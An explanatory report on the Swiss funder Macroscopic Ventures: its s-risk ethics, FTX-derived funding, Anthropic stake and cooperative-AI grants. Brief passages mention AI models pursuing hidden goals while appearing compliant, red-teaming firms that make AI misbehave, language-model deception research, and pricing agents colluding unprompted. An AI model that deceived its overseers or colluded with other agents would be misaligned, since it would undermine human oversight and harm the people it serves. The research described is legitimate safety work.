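# Macroscopic Ventures as a funder of AI safety and s-risk reduction

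## What Macroscopic Ventures is and why it funds what it does

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. Much of its work is in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Discussion of AI risk tends to centre on human extinction, but Macroscopic's founders and staff also worry about futures in which humanity or its machines survive and there is enormous suffering.

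Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded the organisation in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki. The wiki is run by the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument where money and effort do the most good. The entry still had the Polaris name in December 2023. By 2025 the organisation was recruiting as Macroscopic Ventures, so it probably changed its name again between those dates.

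Macroscopic Ventures is based in Basel, according to its profile on the job site Idealist. In a 2026 job post, it said it had a team of 14 and would deploy up to $100 million that year. The areas listed in the post were AI (governance, policy, welfare and cooperative AI), "societal long-term risks" from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors, and animal welfare.

Much of the thinking behind this list appears in essays by Althaus and by people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that Macroscopic has funded. These essays are not grantmaking policy, and the earliest is older than Macroscopic.

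### Suffering risks and extinction risks

That earliest essay is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which Althaus wrote with Lukas Gloor. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an event that brings about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to all the future suffering that people today could still affect. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, defines s-risks more concretely, as risks of intense suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

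A virus that killed every human would cause human extinction. The future would lose people and whatever was good in their lives, but no human would be left to suffer. As an example of an s-risk, *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes computer simulations so complex that the individuals inside them are sentient, meaning they can have experiences. A future civilisation could flourish while running billions upon billions of these simulations with miserable inhabitants.

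Althaus and Gloor illustrate the same point with a future containing 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, so by most standards humanity would have realised its potential. Yet the unhappy would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived, and the event that created them would count as an s-risk.

Writers differ on whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk, which can confuse readers of funders' descriptions. Althaus and Gloor keep the two separate, while ignoranceprior and colleagues count s-risks as existential risks because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

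### The moral views behind the priorities

In Macroscopic Ventures' *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement from 2025, the organisation named the values it wanted applicants to share: suffering-focused ethics and longtermism.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that these views differ considerably in strictness. On the milder views, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. On the strictest, no amount of good can make up for certain forms of suffering. A related position, the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new lives. It holds that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. The advertisement doesn't specify which of these positions Macroscopic's staff hold.

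Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It combines a moral claim, that future beings matter and may vastly outnumber those alive now, with a practical one, that people today can predictably benefit them. The practical claim is easier to doubt, because the effects of small changes made now may fade or reverse unpredictably over centuries, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni's answer is to look for conditions that, once established, last for a very long time, and to influence which of them comes about. AI might create such conditions, because a capable system with fixed goals would have reason to protect those goals from later change. But DiGiovanni accepts that it may be very hard to tell which lasting conditions are dangerous.

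Together, the two views change what a donor should want from AI safety. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. Let H be the expected happiness and S the expected suffering if humanity survives, and let r be the units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Survival is then good in expectation only if H/S is greater than r. If H/S is 10, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (r = 1) should buy as many tickets as possible, while someone with r = 100 should spend the money on removing the terrible tickets.

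Nobody knows the ratio. Althaus and Gloor thought it was greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, but rejected the figure of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them privately. They recommended that people with suffering-focused values compromise and cooperate with those working to prevent human extinction, rather than oppose their efforts.

There are good reasons to reject this order of priorities. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which matters a lot to anyone who expects the future to go well and weighs happiness and suffering equally. Another argument is that survival lets people reflect and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that humans have often already lost control in futures with s-risks, so there may be nobody able to correct anything.

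The practical case for s-risk work is largely that few people do it, so the best opportunities are more likely to remain open. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor knew of only one organisation focused mainly on s-risks, their own publisher. Donors can find the neglect argument persuasive without holding suffering-focused views.

### Conflict between AI systems

The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic Ventures, last edited in April 2026, lists three aims for the organisation's work in AI: reducing existential risks from conflict, reducing catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving AI welfare.

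The concern about conflict is that AI systems may come to bargain on behalf of companies, armies or states (their "principals"), and that bargaining can fail even when every party behaves sensibly. For example, two AI systems might have to divide a resource worth 10. An even split gives each 5, while fighting destroys most of the resource and leaves each with 1. Before talks begin, each can irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 7.

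If only one system binds itself, it benefits, because the other does better to take the remaining 3 than to fight and get 1. If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 14, no deal is possible, and each ends with 1.

Now suppose neither can see the other's choice, and each expects the other to bind itself with probability p. Binding then yields 7 − 6p on average and staying flexible yields 5 − 2p, so binding is better whenever p is below one half. If the two are alike and cannot coordinate, the stable result is that each binds itself half the time. They then fight in a quarter of cases and get 4 each on average, while an even split would give each 5.

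Threats add a further danger. Suppose one system demands payment and threatens to destroy something the other values. To make the threat credible, it may bind itself to carry it out. If the target has bound itself never to pay, which is a reasonable defence against extortion, the first system then does the damage, leaving both worse off. Althaus and Gloor point out in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that if only one side is compassionate, the callous side can threaten to create suffering. A failed negotiation could then cause an s-risk that neither side wanted for its own sake.

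Both systems in the example serve their principals faithfully, which helps show why DiGiovanni thinks alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, would not by itself prevent s-risks. This view motivates cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems and the people they act for can cooperate and avoid conflict. In the example, it would help if each system could inspect the other's commitments before making its own, or could make a commitment that lapses when the other side offers a fair split. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a Macroscopic grantee, supports research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. DiGiovanni also recommends some kinds of decision theory, along with AI designs less prone to destructive conflict.

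Some of these abilities can do harm as well as good. For example, a system that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat.

### Misuse by malevolent or fanatical people

For malevolence, the main statement of the case comes from one of Macroscopic's founders. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use the word "malevolent" for people with highly elevated levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Mild forms are common, and the essay is about the extreme end. The argument goes in steps:

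1. Malevolent people often gain power. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the obvious cases, with Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot among many others. The traits tend to come with a craving for power and may help people to get it.
2. In power, they do more harm than others would in their place. Some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, governed far less destructively.
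3. The damage can last. Such leaders make war, arms races and permanent totalitarian rule more likely.
4. Advanced technology raises the stakes. A dictator with obedient AI, and perhaps a digitally extended life, might never lose power, and nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic one.
5. Other people can lower the odds, for example by developing tests of malevolence that a clever liar cannot cheat, or by strengthening the political institutions that keep such people out of office.

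Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence for step 3 as fairly weak. They also note that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused disasters, which would bias step 2.

The main objection is that ideology and circumstances, such as political collapse, explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann grant much of this, writing that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They reply that work on personality is more neglected, since tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government. They also cite studies in which people with dark traits were more drawn to political violence and extremism, and note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm.

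The comparison with Stalin's successors is suggestive, though they also ruled in different circumstances. The point about scarce effort is a reason to fund work on personality, but it doesn't help answer what causes atrocities. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, is lukewarm, rating the problem "sometimes recommended" and citing fewer good opportunities for work than in the charity's top-priority areas.

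Macroscopic's current list includes both fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors. The two differ in motive. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering, while fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, although that result depends on debatable choices about how to group and classify events.

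The essay also includes a survey of 1,084 people. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan said that if hell did not exist, humans should create it to punish evil people forever, and gave consistent answers to related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the share was 19 to 25 percent. Answers to such an abstract question are a poor guide to what people would do with real power, but they suggest that more than a handful of tyrants wish for endless punishment.

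One could object that conquerors without much ideology, such as Genghis Khan, have also killed on a vast scale, and that the better remedy is to keep power spread out. From an s-risk point of view, however, a mere conqueror has no reason to want his victims to suffer forever, and can be bargained with. Althaus, in a discussion of fanaticism on the EA Forum, adds that material scarcity may ease in a rich future, so disputes would be more about ultimate values, on which fanatics are unlikely to compromise.

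AI that reliably obeys its owner offers no protection when the owner is the danger. Work on this risk therefore focuses on who has access to powerful AI. Compute governance controls who can obtain and run the large numbers of specialised chips that advanced AI requires, and information security protects AI developers from intruders who would copy their models. These measures keep powerful systems away from outsiders but do little about a malevolent or fanatical person who already runs the company or the government. For this reason, the essay on fanaticism also recommends work to prevent coups carried out with the help of AI.

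### AI systems that may be able to suffer

AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems can have interests or experiences that matter morally, and what would follow if they do. AI systems could be harmed without any conflict and without anyone intending it. Althaus and Gloor describe a powerful AI, or an economy run by AI, that builds worker robots and runs huge simulations in pursuit of its goals. If some of that software can suffer, and avoiding suffering is not among the goals, then even the slightest gain in efficiency would be enough reason to run it. Software is also easy to copy, so the number of suffering systems could be immense.

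DiGiovanni offers factory farming as a precedent. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The animals' suffering was a side effect of meat production, not its purpose.

The argument depends on whether digital minds can suffer. Some theories of consciousness allow for it, but DiGiovanni calls the matter philosophically controversial. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that the same indifferent processes might also produce happy minds, but they argue that anyone who gives suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness should still expect the bad to outweigh the good.

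Research on consciousness and moral status (whose interests count, and for how much) comes first because developers need some answer to know whether to change how they treat a system, and funders need one to know which protections are worth paying for. The grant-search service Granted AI includes both subjects in its summary of what Macroscopic supports.

### How the stated priorities changed

Under its earlier names, the organisation described itself in more academic terms. Its December 2023 EA Forum entry, under the name Polaris Ventures, gave its purpose as improving the quality of life of future generations, and its fields as AI, decision theory, game theory, cause prioritisation, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. Earlier versions in the entry's edit history list the same fields under the name Center for Emerging Risk Research. Decision theory is the study of how an agent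 should choose, and game theory of how agents choose when the result depends on what others do. Population ethics compares futures that contain different numbers of people.

By 2026, practical problems had replaced most of these subjects on the list, but the subjects still underlie Macroscopic's work. The bargaining example above is ordinary game theory, and the Asymmetry is a position in population ethics. The aim of reducing conflict that involves AI clearly continues the earlier interest in peace and conflict studies. Policy, AI welfare and the prevention of misuse had no entries of their own in the earlier list.

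Two of Macroscopic's current funding areas extend beyond AI. One is reason and democracy, which is close to the political measures in the essay on fanaticism, such as safeguarding liberal democracies and reducing polarisation. The other is animal welfare, where the suffering is already happening and the case for action does not depend on forecasts about AI.

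## Where the money comes from

Macroscopic's first large sum came from co-founder Ruairi Donnelly's pay at a cryptocurrency company. Donnelly was among the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and became chief of staff at FTX, a closely linked crypto exchange, when it launched in 2019. Some of the resulting money later went into Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude.

### The FTX tokens

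FTX created a digital token called FTT for use on its exchange and let early employees buy it for 5 cents. American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from February 2023, describes how Donnelly used the offer. He asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for tokens:

$562,000 ÷ $0.05 = 11.24 million tokens

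Public trading opened weeks later at $1. At that price the tokens were worth about $11.2 million on paper, 20 times the salary Donnelly had given up for them.

At Donnelly's request, FTX sent his tokens as a grant to the charity he had co-founded, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the charity's financial statements. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. CryptoPotato, a news site that also summarised the Journal's report, adds that most of the charity's wealth came from this transfer. Donnelly left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to concentrate on the charity. One of his colleagues there also donated $30,000 worth of FTT.

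FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its customers lost access to their accounts. The charity, by then called Polaris Ventures, had about $30 million on the exchange. According to CryptoPotato, Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar, which would have given the charity some money immediately and the buyer whatever the bankruptcy eventually paid out. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* also reports the attempted sale and says Polaris filed a motion to unlock the money.

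Both news sites give $150 million as the total value of Polaris's assets, including the $30 million on FTX. But CryptoSlate contradicts itself by also giving $150 million as the amount Polaris earned from selling its tokens in 2019 and 2020. Sales on that scale are hard to believe, because Polaris would have needed an average price of more than $13 per token, and its equity in late 2020 was only about $45 million. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary says only that the sales made "millions of dollars".

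It could matter in the bankruptcy whether the tokens had belonged to FTX or to Donnelly. In December 2022, the bankrupt FTX companies said they would arrange the return of money donated to charities and political campaigns and would sue recipients who refused, CryptoSlate reported. A gift from an employee's wages would be harder to reclaim than a grant from FTX, which might fall under that policy.

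Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, argued that the tokens were a gift out of Donnelly's wages. *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from Halperin's law firm, Mintz, states that the tokens stood for unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". Halperin also said that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. The word "grant" in the charity's accounts doesn't settle whether the tokens came out of wages, because an employer can send an employee's pay to a third party at the employee's request.

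There appears to be no published account of how Polaris's claim on FTX ended, or of any claim by the FTX estate against Polaris.

### What the reported balances mean

Reported figures for the organisation's wealth rose and fell steeply within three years.

| Date | Reported amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | equity | EA Forum |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million | equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
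| September 2021 | about $550 million | equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | assets | EA Forum |
| February 2023 | about $150 million | assets, including $30 million on FTX | CryptoPotato |

The earlier figures measure equity, which is what an organisation owns minus what it owes, while the later ones measure assets, so the two are not strictly comparable. The fall after September 2021 is still far too large for grants to explain. Even in 2025, the organisation gave only about $30 million, according to the EA Forum wiki. Cryptocurrency prices rose sharply in 2021 and collapsed in 2022, which suggests that tokens made up much of the total, but the published figures have no breakdown.

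An illiquid asset is one that its owner cannot quickly sell at the stated price. If a charity owns 10 million tokens and the most recent buyer paid $50 for one, the charity can report them as worth $500 million. But if buyers want only 20,000 tokens a day at that price, selling them all would take 500 days, and selling faster would push the price down. The price may also collapse before the charity has finished selling, as FTT's did when FTX failed.

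A private company can also block the sale of its shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic that any transfer of its stock without its board's approval "is void". The warning named eight trading platforms. An early investor could therefore hold very valuable shares but be unable to use them to pay a grantee.

For these reasons, the $550 million reported in 2021 was never a grants budget. The $150 million reported in 2023 is too old to be a good guide to the present. In 2026 Macroscopic planned to put up to $100 million into grants and investments, and at that maximum rate $150 million would last 18 months. Its holdings have probably grown since 2023, most likely because of its Anthropic shares, but it doesn't seem to have published a recent balance.

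### The Anthropic stake

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as its stated priority. It raised $124 million that year in its Series A, the first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn led the round, according to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Anthropic*. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. The Center invested again in the 2022 Series B, which raised $580 million. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and two of his colleagues joined it.

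FTX supplied about $500 million of the Series B, so all the other investors together put in about $80 million. The Center could have invested at most that much in the round, and probably invested much less. For the Series A, the only upper limit on its investment is the size of the round.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported an offer price of $83 and a first-day close of just over $97. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value that day at $1.5 trillion, while *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put it at over $1.3 trillion. The two valuations may use prices from different times of day, since the shares briefly traded above $111 before falling by roughly the same proportion to about $97.

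Macroscopic has no published value for its stake in Anthropic, and the amounts it invested are not enough to calculate one. Anthropic has raised money many times since 2022, and each time a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller fraction of it. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the public offering alone. If Macroscopic held 0.01 percent of Anthropic, a figure chosen only for illustration, its stake would be worth $130 million at a company value of $1.3 trillion. That is more than the most Macroscopic planned to deploy in 2026.

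There is no public record of Macroscopic selling Anthropic shares. The EA Forum entry lists the two rounds under "past investments", but "past" probably means only that the investments were made some time ago, not that Macroscopic has sold, because the entry also uses the word for grants. If Macroscopic still holds the shares, it may have to wait before selling. City AM's *Baillie Gifford in line for Anthropic windfall*, written before the listing, mentions a lock-up, a period after a listing during which early backers cannot sell.

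The price could change a lot in the meantime. Stan reported that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Most of Macroscopic's early wealth came from a single token, and a large Anthropic stake would again make its budget depend on one asset.

### Other investments

Macroscopic has also backed younger and much smaller organisations whose business is AI safety. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions. Gray Swan looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave and sells protection against them. Seldon Lab helps new AI safety and security companies get started, and Halcyon Ventures is an investment fund in the same area. The size of these investments does not appear to be public.

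Unlike grant money, invested money may come back with a profit and pay for something else. Investment suits work with paying customers, such as security testing, much better than research on the moral status of AI, whose results nobody is likely to buy. Investing in safety companies also avoids the main objection to the Anthropic stake, since these companies are not racing to build the most powerful models. But they depend on AI developers for some of their business, which could make them reluctant to publish embarrassing findings about a customer.

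### Should a safety funder own part of an AI developer?

The simplest argument for profiting from Anthropic is that somebody was going to, and a nonprofit will spend its profits on reducing risk. A less obvious argument is that if AI advances quickly, safety work becomes more urgent and shares in AI companies become more valuable, so the funder has the most money when money is most useful.

For example, suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar of grants does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary investment will be worth $12 million either way. AI shares will be worth $20 million if progress is fast and $4 million if it is slow, which also averages $12 million. Counting the good done by one dollar under slow progress as one unit:

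- The ordinary investment yields (12 × 3 + 12 × 1) ÷ 2 = 24 million units.
- The AI shares yield (20 × 3 + 4 × 1) ÷ 2 = 32 million units.

The shares do a third more good although they are no more profitable on average. But they are of little use to a funder that can't sell them before the most dangerous period comes, and Anthropic's first outside investors waited more than five years for a public market.

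Supporters also hope that investors who care about safety will influence Anthropic. The experience of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, is not encouraging. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about him. His stake would be worth billions of dollars, and he served as a non-voting board observer. He told the newspaper that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. If Moskovitz could not get the pace he wanted, a smaller shareholder probably can't either. Early investors may still have affected decisions that outsiders never heard about.

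Influence may also weaken now that Anthropic has public shareholders. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Critics quoted in the press expect shareholders to test the company's commitment to safety. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

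A more serious charge is that safety-minded investors helped create another competitor in the race they feared. The usual reply is that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, since well-known AI researchers rarely struggle to raise funds. The history only partly supports this. One of Anthropic's investors said on a podcast that more than 20 venture capital firms turned the company down, and people in effective altruism circles invested first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a venture firm, Spark Capital, led a round in 2023.

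The early money probably made Anthropic's start easier, and perhaps faster. But the company might have survived without it, by accepting worse terms or finding a willing firm after more refusals. Macroscopic's own responsibility is smaller still, because it was one of several investors in the Series A and a minor one in the Series B. Whether a faster start was bad also depends on one's view of Anthropic. Its defenders believe a careful developer at the front improves the behaviour of the others, while its critics believe it makes everyone hurry.

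The conflict of interest would exist even if the investment had no effect on the speed of AI development. A funder that owns Anthropic shares has a financial reason to be lenient toward Anthropic, to support critics of Anthropic's competitors, and to prefer policies that don't reduce the company's profits. These incentives can influence even a funder acting in good faith. Grantees may also soften their criticism of Anthropic if they believe their funder's budget depends on the company, even when the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

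Several of Macroscopic's priorities could conflict with Anthropic's interests. Controls on AI chips could raise Anthropic's costs. Protections for AI systems that may be able to suffer could restrict how it trains and sells its models. People working to prevent AI-assisted coups have to consider whether the leaders of an AI company, including Anthropic, might abuse their power. There is no public evidence that the stake in Anthropic has changed any of Macroscopic's grants, but outsiders would find such an effect hard to detect because funders rarely publish the applications they turn down.

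One reply is that Macroscopic is a nonprofit, so a higher share price funds more grants and does not make its staff rich. Moskovitz and Tuna similarly moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. This removes the crudest motive, personal profit, but the organisation still has a reason to want a larger budget. Its staff may sincerely believe that a larger budget is good for the world, which could make the bias harder for them to notice.

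Macroscopic could reduce the conflict by publishing the size of its stake, or by keeping people who manage its investments out of decisions on grants that affect Anthropic. Selling the shares would reduce the conflict more and turn a paper gain into money for grants. But Macroscopic would then lose the advantage in the example above, because its shares would no longer make it richer as AI speeds up.

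## What the grants have paid for

Macroscopic's two largest grants with published amounts both date from 2021 and paid for research on cooperative AI. For most later grants, the recipient's name is easier to find than the amount.

### Cooperative AI

In May 2021 the organisation, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds researchers. An early Foundation web page named five prospective trustees, including Macroscopic's co-founder Ruairi Donnelly and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The Center invested in Anthropic that same year. This overlap is relevant to the conflict of interest described above, although the Foundation's early grants all went to university researchers.

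In September 2021 the Center committed another $3 million, this time directly to Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum wiki. The money was for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* page reports that the Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 to the same lab. The Foundation's money also came from the Center, so the two grants are not independent endorsements of the lab.

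The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. Standard game theory may not fit them well, partly because software can be copied. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. Two humans may well end up with 1 point each. But two identical programs in identical positions will make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, which arguably gives them a reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, which is one reason the subject needs decision theory as well as computer science.

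By December 2024 the Foundation had listed 12 grants of its own:

| Researchers | University | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | The lab described above |
| Foerster, Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Agents that learn alongside other learners |
| Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | A contest in cooperation |
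| Khan | University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Influencing how an opponent learns |
| Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Cooperation that nobody designed |
| Gerstgrasser, Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Leaders whose commitments help others cooperate |
| Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | AI that serves a group |
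| Gerstenberg, Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Jaques, Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Chakraborty, Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | How cooperative norms emerge |

These come to roughly $3.1 million, about a fifth of the original commitment. The Foundation also pays for staff and events, and it has made further grants since. Its *Research Grants 2025* call introduced a track for early-career researchers and excluded educational and advocacy projects.

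The MIT grant paid for a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. Contestants entered AI agents in Melting Pot, an existing set of simulated worlds in which the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. The organisers had created new material for Melting Pot.

In a simple game of this type, four farmers share an irrigation ditch. A farmer who clears it loses 2, and all four farmers then gain 1 each. The group gains 4 − 2 = 2 each time, but the farmer who does the work ends up 1 worse off, so each would rather wait for somebody else to do it.

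Agents that have trained together may solve the problem with a habit only they share, such as clearing the ditch in a fixed order. If one of them joins three agents that haven't learned the order, the ditch may stay blocked, or one agent may do all the work. The contest therefore tested how well agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners in new situations. Its scenarios required coordination, bargaining, and making and enforcing commitments.

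The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, who competed for $10,000 in prizes, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants. That is a lot of participation for a grant of $134,175. The Foundation does not say in its summary how much the best entries improved on earlier agents. Even a large improvement in small simulated worlds may not carry over to language models that negotiate real contracts. Several later grants, including those to Jaques and Levine and to Chakraborty and Wellman, fund research on language models.

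Ariel Procaccia's project is more mathematical. It studies how an AI system should act for several people who want different things. Suppose policy A is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben, while policy B is worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Policy A has the higher total, 10 to 9. But nobody knows how one unit of Ben's satisfaction compares with one of Ann's. Measuring Ben's satisfaction in units a tenth the size changes his numbers to 10 and 40, which gives B the higher total, 45 to 19.

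Multiplying the numbers, a method called Nash welfare, avoids this because B wins on both scales, by 20 to 9 on the first and by 200 to 90 on the second. Procaccia's team is also studying voting methods, which need only each person's ranking of the options. Either approach could help an AI system act for people who can't agree on a common measure of what they want, though developers would be free not to use it.

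The Foundation also publishes its own research. Its 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argues that groups of interacting AI agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. The dangers it covers include collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics and "emergent agency". For example, sellers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, and trading agents might crash a market by reacting to one another's sales. In emergent agency, a group of limited agents starts to behave like a single, more capable agent with aims that none of its members has. Testing each agent alone could miss all of these dangers.

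In June 2026 the Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a funding call of up to $10 million for research on such risks. Google's charitable arm supported the call. Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* credits the 2025 report and two papers from Google DeepMind and ARIA with inspiring the call, so each of these funders was partly drawing on its own work. Still, much larger institutions than the Foundation are now paying for research on a subject that Macroscopic began funding in 2021. It is not clear how much of the $10 million comes from the Foundation, and so perhaps from Macroscopic's original commitment. The call closed in early August. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated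 guide for grant seekers, recorded no awards as of November 1, 2026.

### S-risk research

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how advanced AI could lead to s-risks, including through conflict between AI systems. The EA Forum entry on Macroscopic lists the Center as a past grantee without giving an amount or date. The 2016 essay by Althaus and Gloor, which is among the Center's best-known work, appeared three years before Macroscopic existed, so it can't be a result of the funding.

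The Center also has other funding. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, gave it $200,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. Nobody can tell whether it would survive losing Macroscopic's support without knowing the Center's budget and Macroscopic's share of it. Because its mission is so unusual, the Center probably has fewer potential replacement funders than, say, a lab that tests AI models for companies.

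The Center on Long-Term Risk also makes grants to other people and organisations through a fund for reducing s-risks, particularly those from advanced AI. Donors pay into the fund, and its managers choose the recipients by simple majority. Under the Center's rules, the fund gives nothing to the Center itself because of the conflict of interest, so the Center has to raise its own budget separately.

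Althaus's connection to both organisations probably helps Macroscopic judge the Center's research, but it makes the grant weaker evidence that an outsider would value that research.

### AI welfare

New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy program studies the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems. In May 2024 it announced a $6 million endowment. The EA Forum entry lists the program among Macroscopic's past grantees, again without an amount. An endowment can have several donors, so Macroscopic may not have given the whole $6 million.

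An endowment also pays out slowly, because the university invests the money and spends only a small part of it each year. At a spending rate of 4 percent, for instance, $6 million provides $240,000 a year, enough for a few researchers. That income can continue for decades, even if donors lose interest in AI welfare. But most of the money stays invested during the next few years, when developers will be deciding how to treat systems far more capable than today's.

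Granted AI's list of Macroscopic grantees also includes Eleos AI, which studies the possible interests of AI systems; Rethink Priorities, a research group; and another NYU centre, which works on consciousness. The list gives no amounts for these three, and as a third party's summary it is weaker evidence than an announcement by the recipients would be.

### Governance and misuse

The Institute for Law and AI researches how law can reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It is the only governance group among the past grantees listed in the EA Forum entry. Granted AI lists a second, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

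Macroscopic has also funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy. *Regranting in 2026* describes it as a part-time operation with a $35,000 annual budget when it received its first outside funding, a $38,000 grant through Manifund in 2023 and 2024. It now has five full-time staff and has received money from Macroscopic and at least two other funders. The growth is impressive, but there is no good way to divide the credit among the funders.

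None of these organisations works mainly on malevolent or fanatical people, although Macroscopic names that danger as a priority. Their work may still help, since laws on who can use powerful AI, for example, would restrain a would-be dictator as well as a careless company. But there is little public evidence of grants for the more distinctive ideas in Althaus and Baumann's essay, such as tests for malevolence.

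### From research to lower risk

The known results of these grants are mostly research, jobs and institutions. They include a university lab, a contest, a paper accepted by the journal *PNAS* and the report on multi-agent risks. None of this is direct evidence that a risk has fallen.

For the Melting Pot contest to make a war between AI systems less likely, several more things would have to happen:

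1. Agents that do well in the contest's worlds would have to cooperate better in real negotiations too.
2. AI developers would have to use the test, or methods that came out of it, to train the systems they sell.
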